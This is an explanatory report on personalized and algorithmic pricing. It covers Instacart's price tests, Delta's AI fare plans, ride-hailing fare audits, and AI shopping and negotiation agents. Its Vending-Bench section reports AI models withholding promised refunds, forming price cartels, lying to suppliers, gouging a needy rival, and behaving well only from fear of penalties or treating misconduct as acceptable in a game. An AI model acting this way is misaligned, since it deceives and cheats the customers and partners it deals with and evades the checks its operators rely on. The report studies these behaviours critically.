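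Some shoppers saw different discounts on an item that cost everyone the same. Heinz ketchup was $4.99 for all the shoppers at one Washington Safeway, but the crossed-out "original" price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59. This looks like a test of reference prices, to find out whether the ketchup sells better at $4.99 when people think it used to cost more.

### The $1,200 estimate

The study's most quoted figure is that the price differences could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year. Groundwork Collaborative took Instacart's own estimate that such a household spends $363 per person per month on groceries, or $17,424 a year, and multiplied it by the average difference in basket totals, about 7%. (The totals in the table average slightly over 6%, which would give about $1,100.)

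The $1,200 is the gap between a household that always gets the highest total and one that always gets the lowest. It also depends on both households buying all their groceries through Instacart, from stores that are running tests, and shopping much as the researchers did. Instacart said only ten retailers took part. In a later check of 15 retailers, 88 volunteers found similar price differences at Albertsons, Costco, Kroger and Sprouts.

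The most important assumption is that a household stays in the same group all year. Suppose three equally common groups face prices at the lowest level, 3.5% above it and 7% above it. A household that is always in the most expensive group pays about $610 a year more than the average household. But if the software reassigns households at random every week, the differences mostly cancel out, and about two thirds of households end the year within $70 of the average. The researchers saw each volunteer's basket only once, so they couldn't tell how long people stayed in a group. Instacart described the tests as short-term, which would make the smaller difference more likely.

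The estimate also leaves out what retailers do with the results. ZipRecruiter, for example, raised its standard price for everyone after testing random prices. If grocers learned from Instacart's tests which prices they could raise without losing sales, shoppers who were never in a test could also end up paying more.

### Whether the prices were personal

Instacart replied that it assigned customers to groups at random and used no personal or demographic data. The researchers found some support for this. When they compared prices by age, race, gender and income, the differences were small and could easily be due to chance.

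With 193 people, such a comparison can rule out only large effects. If basket totals typically vary by about 2.5% around a store's average, the study would probably have detected a 1% gap between two equal halves of the sample, such as men and women. It would have been much worse at detecting prices based on past behaviour. The researchers did not collect shopping histories in the Safeway sessions, and some volunteers opened an Instacart account just for the study, so the company had little history to use. Prices based on something the researchers never asked about would also have looked random.

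Instacart acknowledged that food brands advertising on its platform may use behavioural data to decide on discounts. Its website also advertised offers targeted by whether customers were new and how close they lived to a competing store. Instacart could therefore personalize offers, but this is not evidence that it personalized the prices in the study.

Instacart's claim that retailers set their own prices was wrong in at least one case. Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added a charge to cover its own costs, and had been testing how large that charge should be. So Instacart, not Target, was experimenting in the two Target sessions. Instacart said those tests had ended.

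### How the program ended

The three groups published their findings on December 9, 2025. At least 12 members of Congress wrote to Instacart or the FTC over the next two weeks, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. Reuters reported on December 17 that the FTC was investigating the pricing software. The agency would not confirm the investigation but said it was disturbed by what it had read. On December 22, Instacart announced that it would immediately stop supporting price tests on individual items. It declined to say how many customers the tests had affected.

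Instacart still lets retailers and brands test promotions and discounts, which can also lead customers to pay different prices for the same item. If a shop charges $5 and gives half its customers a $1 coupon, some people pay $4 and others pay $5. In January 2026, New York's attorney general asked Instacart for more information about its pricing, including its agreements with 14 retailers and brands.

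In the same week that Reuters reported the investigation, Instacart settled a separate case that did not concern its price tests, though people sometimes confuse the two. On December 18, it agreed to refund $60 million to customers after the FTC accused it of advertising free delivery while charging fees, and of enrolling people in paid subscriptions after free trials without properly telling them. Instacart denied wrongdoing.

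### What Delta told investors

Delta's case began with what its executives said about working with Fetcherr, an Israeli company whose AI estimates how demand will respond to fares. In July 2025, Delta was using the system for about 3% of its domestic flights and planned to reach 20% by the end of the year, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Delta Air Lines being questioned about use of AI to set prices*. Fortune (2025) described the plan as a move away from set prices towards fares that depend on the individual.

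That interpretation relied largely on remarks by Glen Hauenstein, then Delta's president. At an investor event in November 2024, he compared the software to a "super analyst" that works around the clock (Leff, 2026, *Delta Will Use AI To Cut Costs*). Airlines traditionally have one team set a list of fares and another decide which are on sale at any moment. Hauenstein wanted to replace both steps with a single price generated for each search, which he described as an offer to "you, the individual".

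Senators Ruben Gallego, Richard Blumenthal and Mark Warner wrote to Delta on July 21, 2025, warning that fares would probably rise "up to each individual consumer's personal 'pain point'" (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2025). That phrase was the senators' own. They attributed another, "personal demand curve", to an investor at the event. They quoted Hauenstein on predicting what people would pay for premium products, which an airline can do without knowing anything about a particular passenger.

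The senators asked which data the system used, and whether the 20% referred to routes, advertised fares or tickets sold. Which of these it was makes a large difference to how many people the system affects. Neither figure shows how many fares, if any, depended on who was searching.

### What Delta denied

Delta replied on August 1, 2025, that it had never used, was not testing and did not plan to use any fare product that "targets customers with individualized prices based on personal data" (Shepardson, 2025). The airline said that the AI used aggregated data to support its analysts, according to PYMNTS's *Delta Says AI Speeds up Market Analysis to Price Airfares*.

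Leff calls this denial misleading because it addressed Delta's current use of personal data and not its plan to generate individual offers. That is partly unfair, since the denial explicitly covered future plans, but it covered only prices based on personal data. If two people search for the same flight in the same minute, one on a phone and the other through a company's travel portal, and the software quotes them different fares on that basis, the denial is true only if Delta doesn't regard the device or the portal as personal data. Leff notes that such clues can help an airline estimate what someone will pay without revealing who they are.

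Some fare requests also include a frequent-flyer number, which an airline can use to customize the flights and prices it offers, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. Thrifty Traveler reported that Fetcherr had advertised "hyper-personalization" and the best price for each customer, then removed the text from its website. Like Instacart's advertising, this text shows what the company was offering to clients, but it doesn't show what Delta bought.

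Little new evidence about individual fares has appeared since then. In August 2026, Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, said that AI could raise the airline's profitability by 50%. Leff attributes this to cost cuts and higher fares, but Bastian's example was mainly about costs. He described a profit margin rising from 10% to 15% as better decisions reduced spending, and mentioned better revenue decisions as another source of gains. Delta told WSB-TV that AI already assists with some pricing decisions (*Delta CEO says AI could mean higher profits*, 2026), and it has repeatedly said that it does not use personal information to set fares.

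Delta repeated its denial in October 2026, when the FTC ordered it and eight other companies to provide information about personalized pricing (Wenk, 2026, *FTC orders companies including Delta to turn over data on personalized pricing*). A class action filed in December alleges that Delta does use AI to set individual ticket prices (Sachs, 2026, *New lawsuit filed against Delta Air Lines alleging use of AI*). If the case goes far enough, the plaintiffs may obtain internal records that nobody outside the company has seen.

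Leff also doubts that an airline could profit by charging a bereaved passenger more, because a rival would offer that passenger a lower fare. That holds only if a rival on the route wants the sale and sets its fares independently. Fetcherr's other clients include WestJet, Virgin Atlantic and VivaAerobus, and members of the House warned in a November 2025 letter that airlines using the same pricing models might end up coordinating their prices (Office of Representative Chuy García, 2025). Such coordination would weaken the protection Leff describes, even if none of the airlines used personal data.

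### The low-battery allegation

Many people also suspect that ride-hailing apps charge customers more when their phones are about to die. The New York City Council made this allegation in November 2026 when it passed a ban on surveillance pricing, citing a whistleblower from a major ride-hailing company. The whistleblower said the company's app charged these customers more because they might have no other way to get home. Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, does not name the whistleblower or the company, and adds that public evidence of surveillance pricing is limited.

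Uber had already denied the practice in June, saying in its *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026) that it does not use battery levels, phone models or other device information to set prices. It was responding to an audit in which 174 volunteers checked Uber and Lyft fares in March and April 2026. Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* reports a typical gap of 42.4% between the lowest and highest groups of prices on the 30 routes that volunteers priced remotely. But the researchers reported no comparison by battery level, so the audit neither supports nor refutes the allegation.

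Riders' experiences can't settle it either. Batteries tend to run low late in the day, when people are going home and fares may be rising for everyone. A rider could correctly notice that their fares are higher when their battery is low, but wrongly conclude that the low battery is the cause.

A better test would assign battery levels at random. Suppose 174 people request the same ride at the same moment, half with nearly empty batteries and half with full ones. If fares otherwise vary by about 5% around the average, the test would probably detect a surcharge of about 2%. If discounts increased that variation to 15%, the test could reliably detect only surcharges of about 6% or more. Repeating the test on many routes would make smaller surcharges detectable.

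### How discounts complicate the evidence

Consumer Reports does not dispute the companies' claim that they don't personalize base fares. Its results suggest that discounts account for much of the variation in prices. In Phoenix, 18 people recorded an Uber fare within the same minute. Their base fares ranged from about $55 to $60, a gap of roughly 9%. After discounts, they would have paid between $41.21 and $56.96, a gap of 38%.

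Uber and Lyft both acknowledge using personal data for promotions. If those data determine who gets a discount, the price people pay is personalized even when the base fare is the same for everyone. Uber's statement about batteries concerned how it sets prices and did not specifically address promotions. No public evidence shows that battery levels affect who receives one.

Some of the discounts also appeared to be false. Consumer Reports judged that 12.4% of the advertised discounts only lowered an inflated "original" fare to about what other people were paying without a discount. Uber objected that there is no single normal fare to compare them with, because demand and driver supply change constantly. But dozens of people on the same route often saw nearly identical prices, and several outside experts took this as evidence of a common starting fare.

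### What an outside audit can detect

Uber's other objections show why ride-hailing prices are harder to audit than grocery prices. A screenshot shows the time only to the minute, while fares can change within seconds. Two phones side by side may report slightly different locations. Uber and Lyft both said that dozens of people requesting the same ride could look like a surge in demand. Christo Wilson, a computer scientist who had previously audited both companies' prices, doubted that so few people could have such a large effect. A grocery item stays in one store, and its price is unlikely to jump because 40 people add it to their carts.

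How large price differences appear also depends on which measure an audit reports. Uber said that more than 80% of the base fares in the data it received were within 5% of the middle fare for their route. That can be true even with a 42.4% gap between the highest and lowest price groups, because a few unusual fares and large discounts determine the extremes.

Consumer Reports originally put the gap at 49.8%. It lowered the figure after Uber used the anonymized data to identify the volunteers and check their requests against its own records. One volunteer had mistakenly recorded prices for rides booked in advance, which generally cost more. Removing that person's five fares reduced the gap by more than seven percentage points. The researchers had no similar access to Uber's records and could not check how it had calculated each price.

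Even accurate data can have several explanations, as the table shows.

| What an audit finds | What could explain it | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Shoppers see different prices at the same moment | A random test, personal data, or small differences in time and place | Repeated checks and the company's rules for assigning prices |
| Prices do not vary with age, race or income | Random assignment, or targeting based on something else | Accounts that differ in only one respect |
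| People with low batteries pay more | A battery surcharge, or higher demand late in the day | Battery levels assigned at random |
| Everyone sees the same price | A uniform price, or personal discounts that arrive later by email | Final prices paid by customers with long histories |

Auditors can create accounts that differ in only one respect, but these new accounts lack long purchase histories. Real customers have those histories but differ from one another in many ways. An audit also can't reveal plans that a company hasn't yet carried out, and much of the concern about Delta involved such plans.

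### What people objected to

Researchers measured price differences on Instacart but found no sign that they depended on personal data. Delta executives described individual offers, but nobody measured any differences in fares. Both cases caused outrage, which suggests that people had more than one objection.

In its Instacart petition, Consumer Reports (2025) demanded that "the price should be the price for everyone" and complained that the company was treating shoppers as guinea pigs. Both complaints still apply when prices are assigned at random, because a shopper who pays 23% more for crackers by chance has still paid more than other people and been part of an experiment without knowing it.

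Many politicians responded as if the problem were profiling. On the day the study appeared, Senator Gallego announced a bill to stop companies from using personal data to set individual prices. The bill would not have prevented Instacart's tests if the company described them accurately. A rule requiring one price for everyone at the same store and time would have prevented them, but it would also have banned ordinary price tests that use no personal data.

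The main fear about Delta was that the airline would work out how badly someone needed to travel. The senators cited a former FTC chair's example of an airline that charges a passenger more after a death in the family. In that example, as in the low-battery allegation and the landlord's rent increase, the seller charges more because the buyer has fewer alternatives. George Slover, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Smalley that consumers also resent losing the anonymity they used to have when a seller set the price.

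Other people were worried about paying more. One traveller told WSB-TV that a 75-minute flight had already cost $400 and that they expected AI to push fares higher. Banning the use of personal data to set fares would not help this traveller if the software raised fares for everyone.

Very little of this opposition would have appeared in sales data. Instacart's managers learned of it from journalists, customers and members of Congress, and then ended the tests. Delta's managers faced similar pressure but kept using AI to help set fares. Its competitors saw an opportunity. Robert Isom, the chief executive of American Airlines, called using AI to trick customers inappropriate and said American would not do it, according to Travel Weekly's *Delta responds to AI pricing controversy*.

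## Language models told to run a shop for profit

Managers at Instacart and Delta decided how to use their pricing software and whether to keep it. In Vending-Bench, a test from the AI safety company Andon Labs, a language model runs a small business itself and is told to make as much money as it can. The test shows how an agent treats customers, suppliers and rivals when profit is its only stated goal. Because the customers are simulated, it shows little about how real shoppers would react.

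### A simulated year of trading

The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, has a model run one vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. The model starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the site. It can search the internet for suppliers, order by email, move stock from storage into the machine, set prices, and keep notes and reminders. Some suppliers try to cheat it, some deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

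The model is scored on its bank balance at the end of the year. According to Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the model is told in its prompt that nothing else counts and that it should "do whatever it takes" to maximize that balance.

In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, but each has its own score.

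*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), the original test, examined whether models could stay on task for months. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged $2,218, while the one human who tried it made $844. But in its worst run, Sonnet mistakenly treated its orders as delivered, declared the business closed and tried to contact the FBI about the daily fee. Models have since become much more competent, and newer reports mostly cover how they make money.

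### Refunds, cartels and invented quotes

In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 promised a $3.50 refund to a simulated customer who had complained about an expired Snickers bar. Opus never paid it, reasoning that every dollar counted. According to Claude World, Opus's year-end review listed refund avoidance as a successful strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars.

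Later Claude models also paid little or nothing in refunds. Opus 4.7 received hundreds of refund requests and paid none, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 paid all of its own and still earned more in the arena. Opus 5 paid a total of $8.54 in refunds across six arena runs, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

Opus 4.6 also persuaded three rival models to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. When one of them, GPT-5.2, ran out of stock, Opus noted that GPT-5.2 badly needed supplies and sold it goods at markups of 22–75%. This is the closest the test comes to personalized pricing, because the price depended on one buyer's need. The machine charges every customer the same price, so an agent can't use it to charge a desperate customer more.

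Price agreements did not always last. In July 2026, Opus 5 competed against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A Ukrainian report, *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), says Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that cost $1.50, then charged $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. But Opus 5 broke the most truces overall, with 11 to Sol's two and Kimi's one. Customers benefit when such deals collapse, because deals that hold raise prices. Claude Opus 4.8 raised its main drink prices by about 34% after agreeing to a deal, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

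Few of the reports give frequencies, but Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counted cartels in a separate set of business simulations. Claude Fable 5 formed them in nine of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in four of 12. If both models were equally prone to collude, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

The table shows the models' average balances in the single-player test and their conduct in both versions. Most of the table comes from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in its context or its reasoning shows it made the number up.

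| Model | Average final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Organized a cartel, lied to suppliers, withheld refunds |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six arena games |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion about 30 times, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
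| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |

The most profitable model never lied, so a model can do very well without dishonesty. But lying can still save money. Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00 for sodas that cost it $1.35, and the supplier matched the false price. Refusing to join cartels can't explain why Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5 in the single-player test, which has no rivals to collude with.

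Newer models do not consistently behave better. Opus 4.8 largely stopped deceiving suppliers, but Fable 5 did it again, and GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers.

### Customers without memories

In the original test, a language model gives each product a reference price, a typical level of sales and a sensitivity to price. Each day, the simulator calculates sales from these numbers, adjusts them for the weekday, month, weather and variety of products, and adds some random variation. The calculation does not depend on how the agent treated anyone the day before.

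Customers in the current version of Andon Labs' simulation can complain, but the company describes no way for an unpaid refund to reduce later sales. The factors it names as affecting sales are the day of the week, season, weather and price. In the arena, customers almost always choose the cheapest machine, even if it is only a penny cheaper and, apparently, even if its operator has failed to pay promised refunds.

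This makes withholding refunds look more profitable than it would be in a real shop. Suppose the machine is due to earn another $4,000 by the end of the year. If an unpaid refund lost even a thousandth of that business, keeping Bonnie's $3.50 would cost $4.

A newer simulator has the same gap. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) based its demand model on sales records from real vending machines and had each agent run 20 machines for 180 days. Demand depends on factors such as price, stock, weather and holidays. An agent that sells an expired product is fined 1,000 yuan, but the machine's customers are just as willing to buy the next day. The fine shows that designers can easily add a penalty once they think of it.

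The missing penalty does not fully explain the conduct. A model's weights stay fixed during a run, and Opus 4.6 decided to keep Bonnie's money before it could have seen any consequences, so that choice must have come from its earlier training and the prompt. The greater danger is that a developer might train models in a simulation like this, where every withheld refund raises the reward. Like the pricing agents that never record a customer's departure, such a model would learn that mistreating people carries no penalty.

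### The office shop that gave things away

Real customers had the opposite effect on an earlier model. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The prompt told the agent, nicknamed Claudius, to generate profits. Its customers were Anthropic employees, who could message it on Slack.

Customers talked Claudius into numerous discount codes and some free items, including a tungsten cube. When one employee questioned a 25% staff discount in a shop where nearly every customer was staff, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes but brought them back within days. It sold other metal cubes for less than it had paid, and the shop lost money overall. Claudius also ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. The customer had volunteered what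 they would pay, which pricing software usually has to estimate.

Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes the second phase, in which the company switched Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It gave Claudius customer records, better search tools and a constant view of what each item had cost, and added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved about eight times as many requests for leniency as it refused, tripled refunds and doubled store credits.

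Anthropic thinks the business may have become profitable despite its chief executive. Requiring Claudius to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price helped more, and tended to raise its prices. The shop expanded to New York and London, and weeks with losses became rare. Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters test the agent in their newsroom, where they found new ways to get things for free.

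Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful made them run the shop like a friend who wants to be nice. This was unfair to customers who accepted the listed price, because others could pay less by pushing for discounts. An agent that gives in easily can end up charging people different prices without estimating what any of them would pay.

### A disposition to extract, or a game

Claudius may have been kind to real customers, and Opus 4.6 ruthless in simulation, more because the models had changed than because the customers were real. The office shop used older models. One of them, Sonnet 4.5, which ran the shop in its later phase, also rejected collusion in Andon Labs' simulation, writing that ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains.

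The newer results may mean that some models are disposed to take whatever they can. Models given the same task behave very differently, so the prompt can't fully explain their behavior. Some also recognize a rule and then break it. Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", and later in the same run considered presenting it as "market stabilization".

The other reading is that the models are following an instruction in what they take to be a game. The prompt says "whatever it takes", and many people who would never cheat a customer will bluff at poker. Opus 4.6 referred to "in-game time", and Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. Arena agents could report each other to a management address, but no action ever followed, which may have suggested that anything was allowed. According to TechFeed, days before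 reports of Opus 5's cartels spread, Anthropic had announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. The reports of cartels and the low rate of deception could both be right if Anthropic mostly tested the model in situations that did not resemble a contest.

However, the game explanation doesn't explain why the models refused some actions. Fable 5 would not commit insurance fraud even when the researchers tried to make it, although a simulated insurer has no more to lose than a simulated customer. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids misconduct that is easy to detect, regardless of how much harm it would do in the real world. Opus 4.8 also seemed to decline unethical actions because it was concerned about penalties. A model that behaves well to avoid penalties may stop when it believes nobody is checking.

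If the prompt causes the misconduct, most of it should disappear when researchers replace "do whatever it takes" with an ordinary request to run a profitable and honest business. If the model misbehaves because it treats the task as a game, it should behave much better in a real shop, even with the original prompt. A model disposed to extract money from people would change little in either case. Making unpaid refunds reduce later sales would improve the simulation but would not help distinguish these explanations, because a greedy agent and a skilled game player would both start paying refunds.

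Comparing the simulation with real shops is feasible. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven real vending machines run by six language models for more than 500 people. The company has since tested agents called Luna and Mona in physical shops, according to Distill Intelligence's *andon labs*. An informative comparison would have to use the same models and prompt as the simulation, and it would need safeguards to compensate anyone the agent cheated.

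### Giving such an agent control of prices

If an agent behaves this way because it thinks it is playing a game, that should not reassure a company much, since an agent could mistake a real shop for a simulation. A company also cannot rely on an agent's knowledge of the law. Opus 5 recognized that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later proposed price floors and dividing products between rivals. Few companies that ask for higher profits would endorse illegal cartels or broken promises to customers, so most of this conduct would count as misaligned extraction in a real business.

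A company could remove some of the agent's incentive to withhold refunds by changing how it scores the agent. If it subtracted each refund from the score as soon as the agent promised it, the agent would gain nothing by failing to pay. But the agent might then stop promising refunds, so the company should subtract the cost of every valid complaint, whether or not the agent offers a refund. It would be safer still to have ordinary software pay valid claims automatically and to block the agent from contacting competitors.

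The company would also need to test every new version, because good behaviour in one model doesn't guarantee it in the next. It should test for generosity as well as greed, using people who push hard for a discount. It may not need a language model for routine decisions, since four of the five that Shi and colleagues tested performed worse than a simple rule-based program.

A second agent is a weak safeguard if it uses the same model. Seymour Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots, which Anthropic attributes to their common model. A supervisor built on Opus 4.6 might likewise have agreed with that model's year-end review that avoiding refunds was a good strategy.

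## Shopping agents that reveal what their users would pay

Language models also act as shopping agents, which search, compare, negotiate or buy on a person's behalf. Meta launched its agent, Muse, on September 8, 2026, and more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up within six weeks, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Shopping is its most common use, and the average purchase is over $200. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can also make purchases. OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month and launched them in Europe on December 2, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026).

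Meta said in a blog post that its personal AI agent, Muse, can negotiate for its users (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). Meta is also working with Shopify and Walmart on the Personal Agent Protocol, a standard that lets a personal agent talk directly to a company's own agent instead of clicking through its website. The company would then have a transcript of how each customer's agent shops.

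### Estimating a limit from a conversation

An agent shops better if it knows something about its user. *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) tested whether a seller could estimate a user's willingness to pay from a conversation with the user's agent. The study used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 in every role. One copy shopped for wireless headphones. Another played a sales assistant who had five headphone models in stock, priced from $49.99 to $399.99, and could take up to 10% off if the buyer asked. After up to four exchanges, a third copy read the transcript, without the price list, and estimated the most the buyer would pay.

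In half of the conversations, the buying agent received a description of a person but no spending limit. One description was of a graduate student for whom every dollar matters, another of a consultant who travels often, and another of an audiophile who had spent thousands of dollars on home audio equipment. The researchers wrote one description for each of six limits, from $50 to $500. In the other half, the agent received the limit as a number, with strict instructions to keep it secret. There were 60 conversations for each limit and type of instruction, or 720 in all.

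The table shows the average estimates. For the third column, another copy of the model first removed clues to the person's identity from the transcripts.

| Intended limit | Estimate from a description | Same, with identity clues removed | Estimate from a secret budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $88 | $91 | $111 |
| $100 | $104 | $112 | $155 |
| $150 | $163 | $173 | $185 |
| $200 | $260 | $241 | $185 |
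| $300 | $377 | $366 | $211 |
| $500 | $510 | $486 | $222 |
| Slope | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.21 |
| Average error | $48 | $50 | $92 |

The slope is how much the estimate rises, on average, for each extra dollar in the intended limit. The estimate rose by a dollar with a description but only 21 cents with a secret budget, so in the second case the model mostly guessed a middling figure for everyone. Even with a slope of one, many individual estimates were inaccurate. Only 58% of the estimates from descriptions were within 25% of the intended limit, compared with 36% for secret budgets.

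Even rough estimates could help a shop earn more. Suppose six customers had exactly these limits, the shop had no costs, and each customer's estimate equalled the average in the table. The best single price would bring in $600, for example from three sales at $200. All six estimates from descriptions are too high, so a shop that charged the full estimate would sell nothing. But if it learned to charge about 77% of each estimate, it would sell to five of the six and earn about $1,090. With the estimates from secret budgets, the best percentage would bring in only about $670. A real shop would gain less because individual estimates vary around the average.

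### Why a secrecy instruction does not close the channel

An agent can keep a budget secret by not mentioning it. If it knows nothing else about the buyer, it asks general questions about features and warranties, whether the budget is $50 or $500. A description of the buyer is harder to hide because it affects which questions are worth asking. The student's agent asked whether it made sense to go from a $50 pair to a $90 pair. The audiophile's agent asked about lossless sound and didn't object to a price of $399.99. An instruction not to discuss money or the user's job would leave many of these differences in place. To hide them all, the agent would have to shop the same way for everyone, which would make the description much less useful.

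Alavi and Nozari call this "role coherence" and argue that no instruction in a prompt can prevent it. Their main evidence, in the third column of the table, is that the slope barely fell when they removed mentions of jobs, hobbies, possessions and personal finances from the transcripts but kept the questions, reactions to prices and final choices.

However, this removal was incomplete. In one of the published edited transcripts, the buyer still asks for something "reasonably priced" and "nothing too fancy". An agent could easily follow an instruction to avoid such remarks. The researchers also never gave an agent both a description and a secrecy instruction, so the two halves of the experiment differ both in what the agent knew and in whether it was told to keep quiet. A secrecy instruction might therefore reduce the leak considerably, even if it can't eliminate it.

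Leaks can also help some buyers. In another version, the researchers rewrote the descriptions without any mention of money. The slope fell to 0.85, but the average estimate for the student rose from $88 to $142. If a shop used these estimates to set prices, a student whose agent didn't mention money could pay more than one whose agent mentioned a tight budget.

### What an all-model test leaves open

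Alavi and Nozari chose the six spending limits themselves instead of measuring them. They decided that a music enthusiast with a comfortable career would pay $300, without asking any music enthusiasts. When they wrote two more descriptions for the same limit, the average estimates were $290 for an investment analyst and $480 for an audio engineer. The reading model was estimating what a person of that type might pay. A student who had saved for months to buy $300 headphones would look like any other student unless the agent had information about the savings.

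The experiment therefore shows that one copy of a model can recognize the type of buyer another copy represents. It doesn't show how closely the estimates match what real people would pay, which ZipRecruiter could check against actual sales. Models' estimates can be far off. In a comparison described in *AI-generated shoppers can give misleading pricing estimates, study finds* (Nordqvist, 2026), simulated shoppers would pay an average of 86% more than real shoppers for a chocolate product, but only 3% more for a glass bottle.

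Using one model for every role may also have made the transcripts easier to interpret, since the model was reading its own habits. Alavi and Nozari expect other models to behave similarly because they all learn to play characters from human writing, but they didn't test any others. No seller used the estimates to set a price, so the experiment measures how much information leaked, not how much anyone overpaid.

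A real seller would have some advantages over the model that read the transcripts. It would know its own prices, which matter a great deal for estimating a buyer's limit. When the researchers removed all dollar amounts from the transcripts, the model still ranked the six buyers correctly but put the audiophile's limit at $1,390 on average. A seller could also correct its estimates over time by checking which offers customers accepted.

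### Hiding the buyer

Alavi and Nozari propose three defences, none of which they tested:

- **A generic request.** An intermediary turns the user's description into a neutral query before it reaches the seller. This would hide the most, but the seller could no longer tailor its advice. The loss would be small if the agent could collect the full list of products and prices and compare them privately, and larger if the seller only quoted prices in conversation.
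- **Changing profiles.** The agent presents a different persona in each session, which makes it harder for a seller to build up a picture of one user. But the seller can still price each conversation separately, so a student whose agent happened to present itself as a consultant might pay more. If every agent pretended to be a student, sellers would soon stop believing them.
- **Pooling users.** A service combines many buyers so that no seller can link a conversation to a particular person. This would stop a seller from adding the conversation to someone's purchase history. However, a seller doesn't need a name to raise the price for whoever is asking about lossless sound.

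New standards may make anonymity harder. Under the Personal Agent Protocol, companies can let any agent browse but require users to sign in before the agent sees their account or makes a booking. According to the protocol's website, companies will also understand their customers better, because one session follows the user across the company's website, data connections and conversations. Linking a user's activity in this way conflicts with the second and third defences.

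Another approach is to check messages before they are sent. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a system for business purchasing in which separate software inspects each message from the buying agent and blocks or rewrites any that reveal a price limit or a shortage of stock. This would catch obvious mistakes, such as telling a supplier that a key part has nearly run out. It would be less effective against a series of questions that are each harmless on their own.

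An agent's offers can also reveal its user's budget. *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations* (2026) proposes running the agent on the user's device and using zero-knowledge proofs, which can prove a statement about a number without revealing the number. But Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, points out that a seller can often work out the budget from the offers. In Rani's example, an agent with a secret budget of $3,000 for health insurance offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950. The second increase, $100, is 40% of the first, $250. If later increases kept shrinking at that rate, the offers would level off at about $3,017, close to the true budget.

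Rani's solution is to add random amounts to the offers, mostly in the early rounds. In 3,000 simulated negotiations, this reduced how often software trained on earlier deals could closely estimate the budget, from about 82–83% of the time to 33–40%. The share of negotiations that ended in a deal also fell, from 97% to 90%, and deals took about 40% longer to reach. The average agreed price rose from 89% to 91% of the budget, which Rani counts as a slight improvement, although it means buyers pay more.

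The simulated agents always raised their offers towards their full budget, which made the original leak unusually easy to exploit. The software only observed the negotiations, whereas a real seller could make test offers to see how the agent responds. A seller who negotiated repeatedly with the same user's agent could also average out much of the randomness.

### When a pricing agent meets a buying agent

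An agent can protect its user by hiding the user's limit or by refusing to pay the full amount. In Xie's model, the seller and the buyer each give their agent a rule for dividing the gains, and neither can override it during the deal.

Suppose the seller's agent estimates that the good is worth *S* to the buyer and has promised to leave the buyer a share *h* of that value. It offers the good at (1 − *h*) × *S*. The buyer's agent makes its own estimate, *B*, and demands a share *k*, so the most it will pay is (1 − *k*) × *B*. They trade only if the offer is no higher than this cap:

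(1 − *h*) × *S* ≤ (1 − *k*) × *B*, which rearranges to *S*/*B* ≤ (1 − *k*)/(1 − *h*).

If both sides choose 20%, the right-hand side is one, so they trade only if the seller's estimate is no higher than the buyer's. Suppose the seller's agent estimates the good's value at $120 and the buyer's agent estimates it at $100. The offer is 80% of $120, or $96, and the cap is 80% of $100, or $80, so they don't trade. This happens even though both sides wanted the buyer to keep a fifth of the value and the buyer's agent thinks the good is worth more than the price.

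With these estimates, the deal would go through only if the seller promised a third of the value or the buyer accepted just 4%. If the seller promises the same share that the buyer demands, and its estimate is equally likely to be above or below the buyer's, half of all possible deals fail. If the seller promised 30% and the buyer demanded 20%, the deal would still go through with a seller's estimate up to 14% higher than the buyer's.

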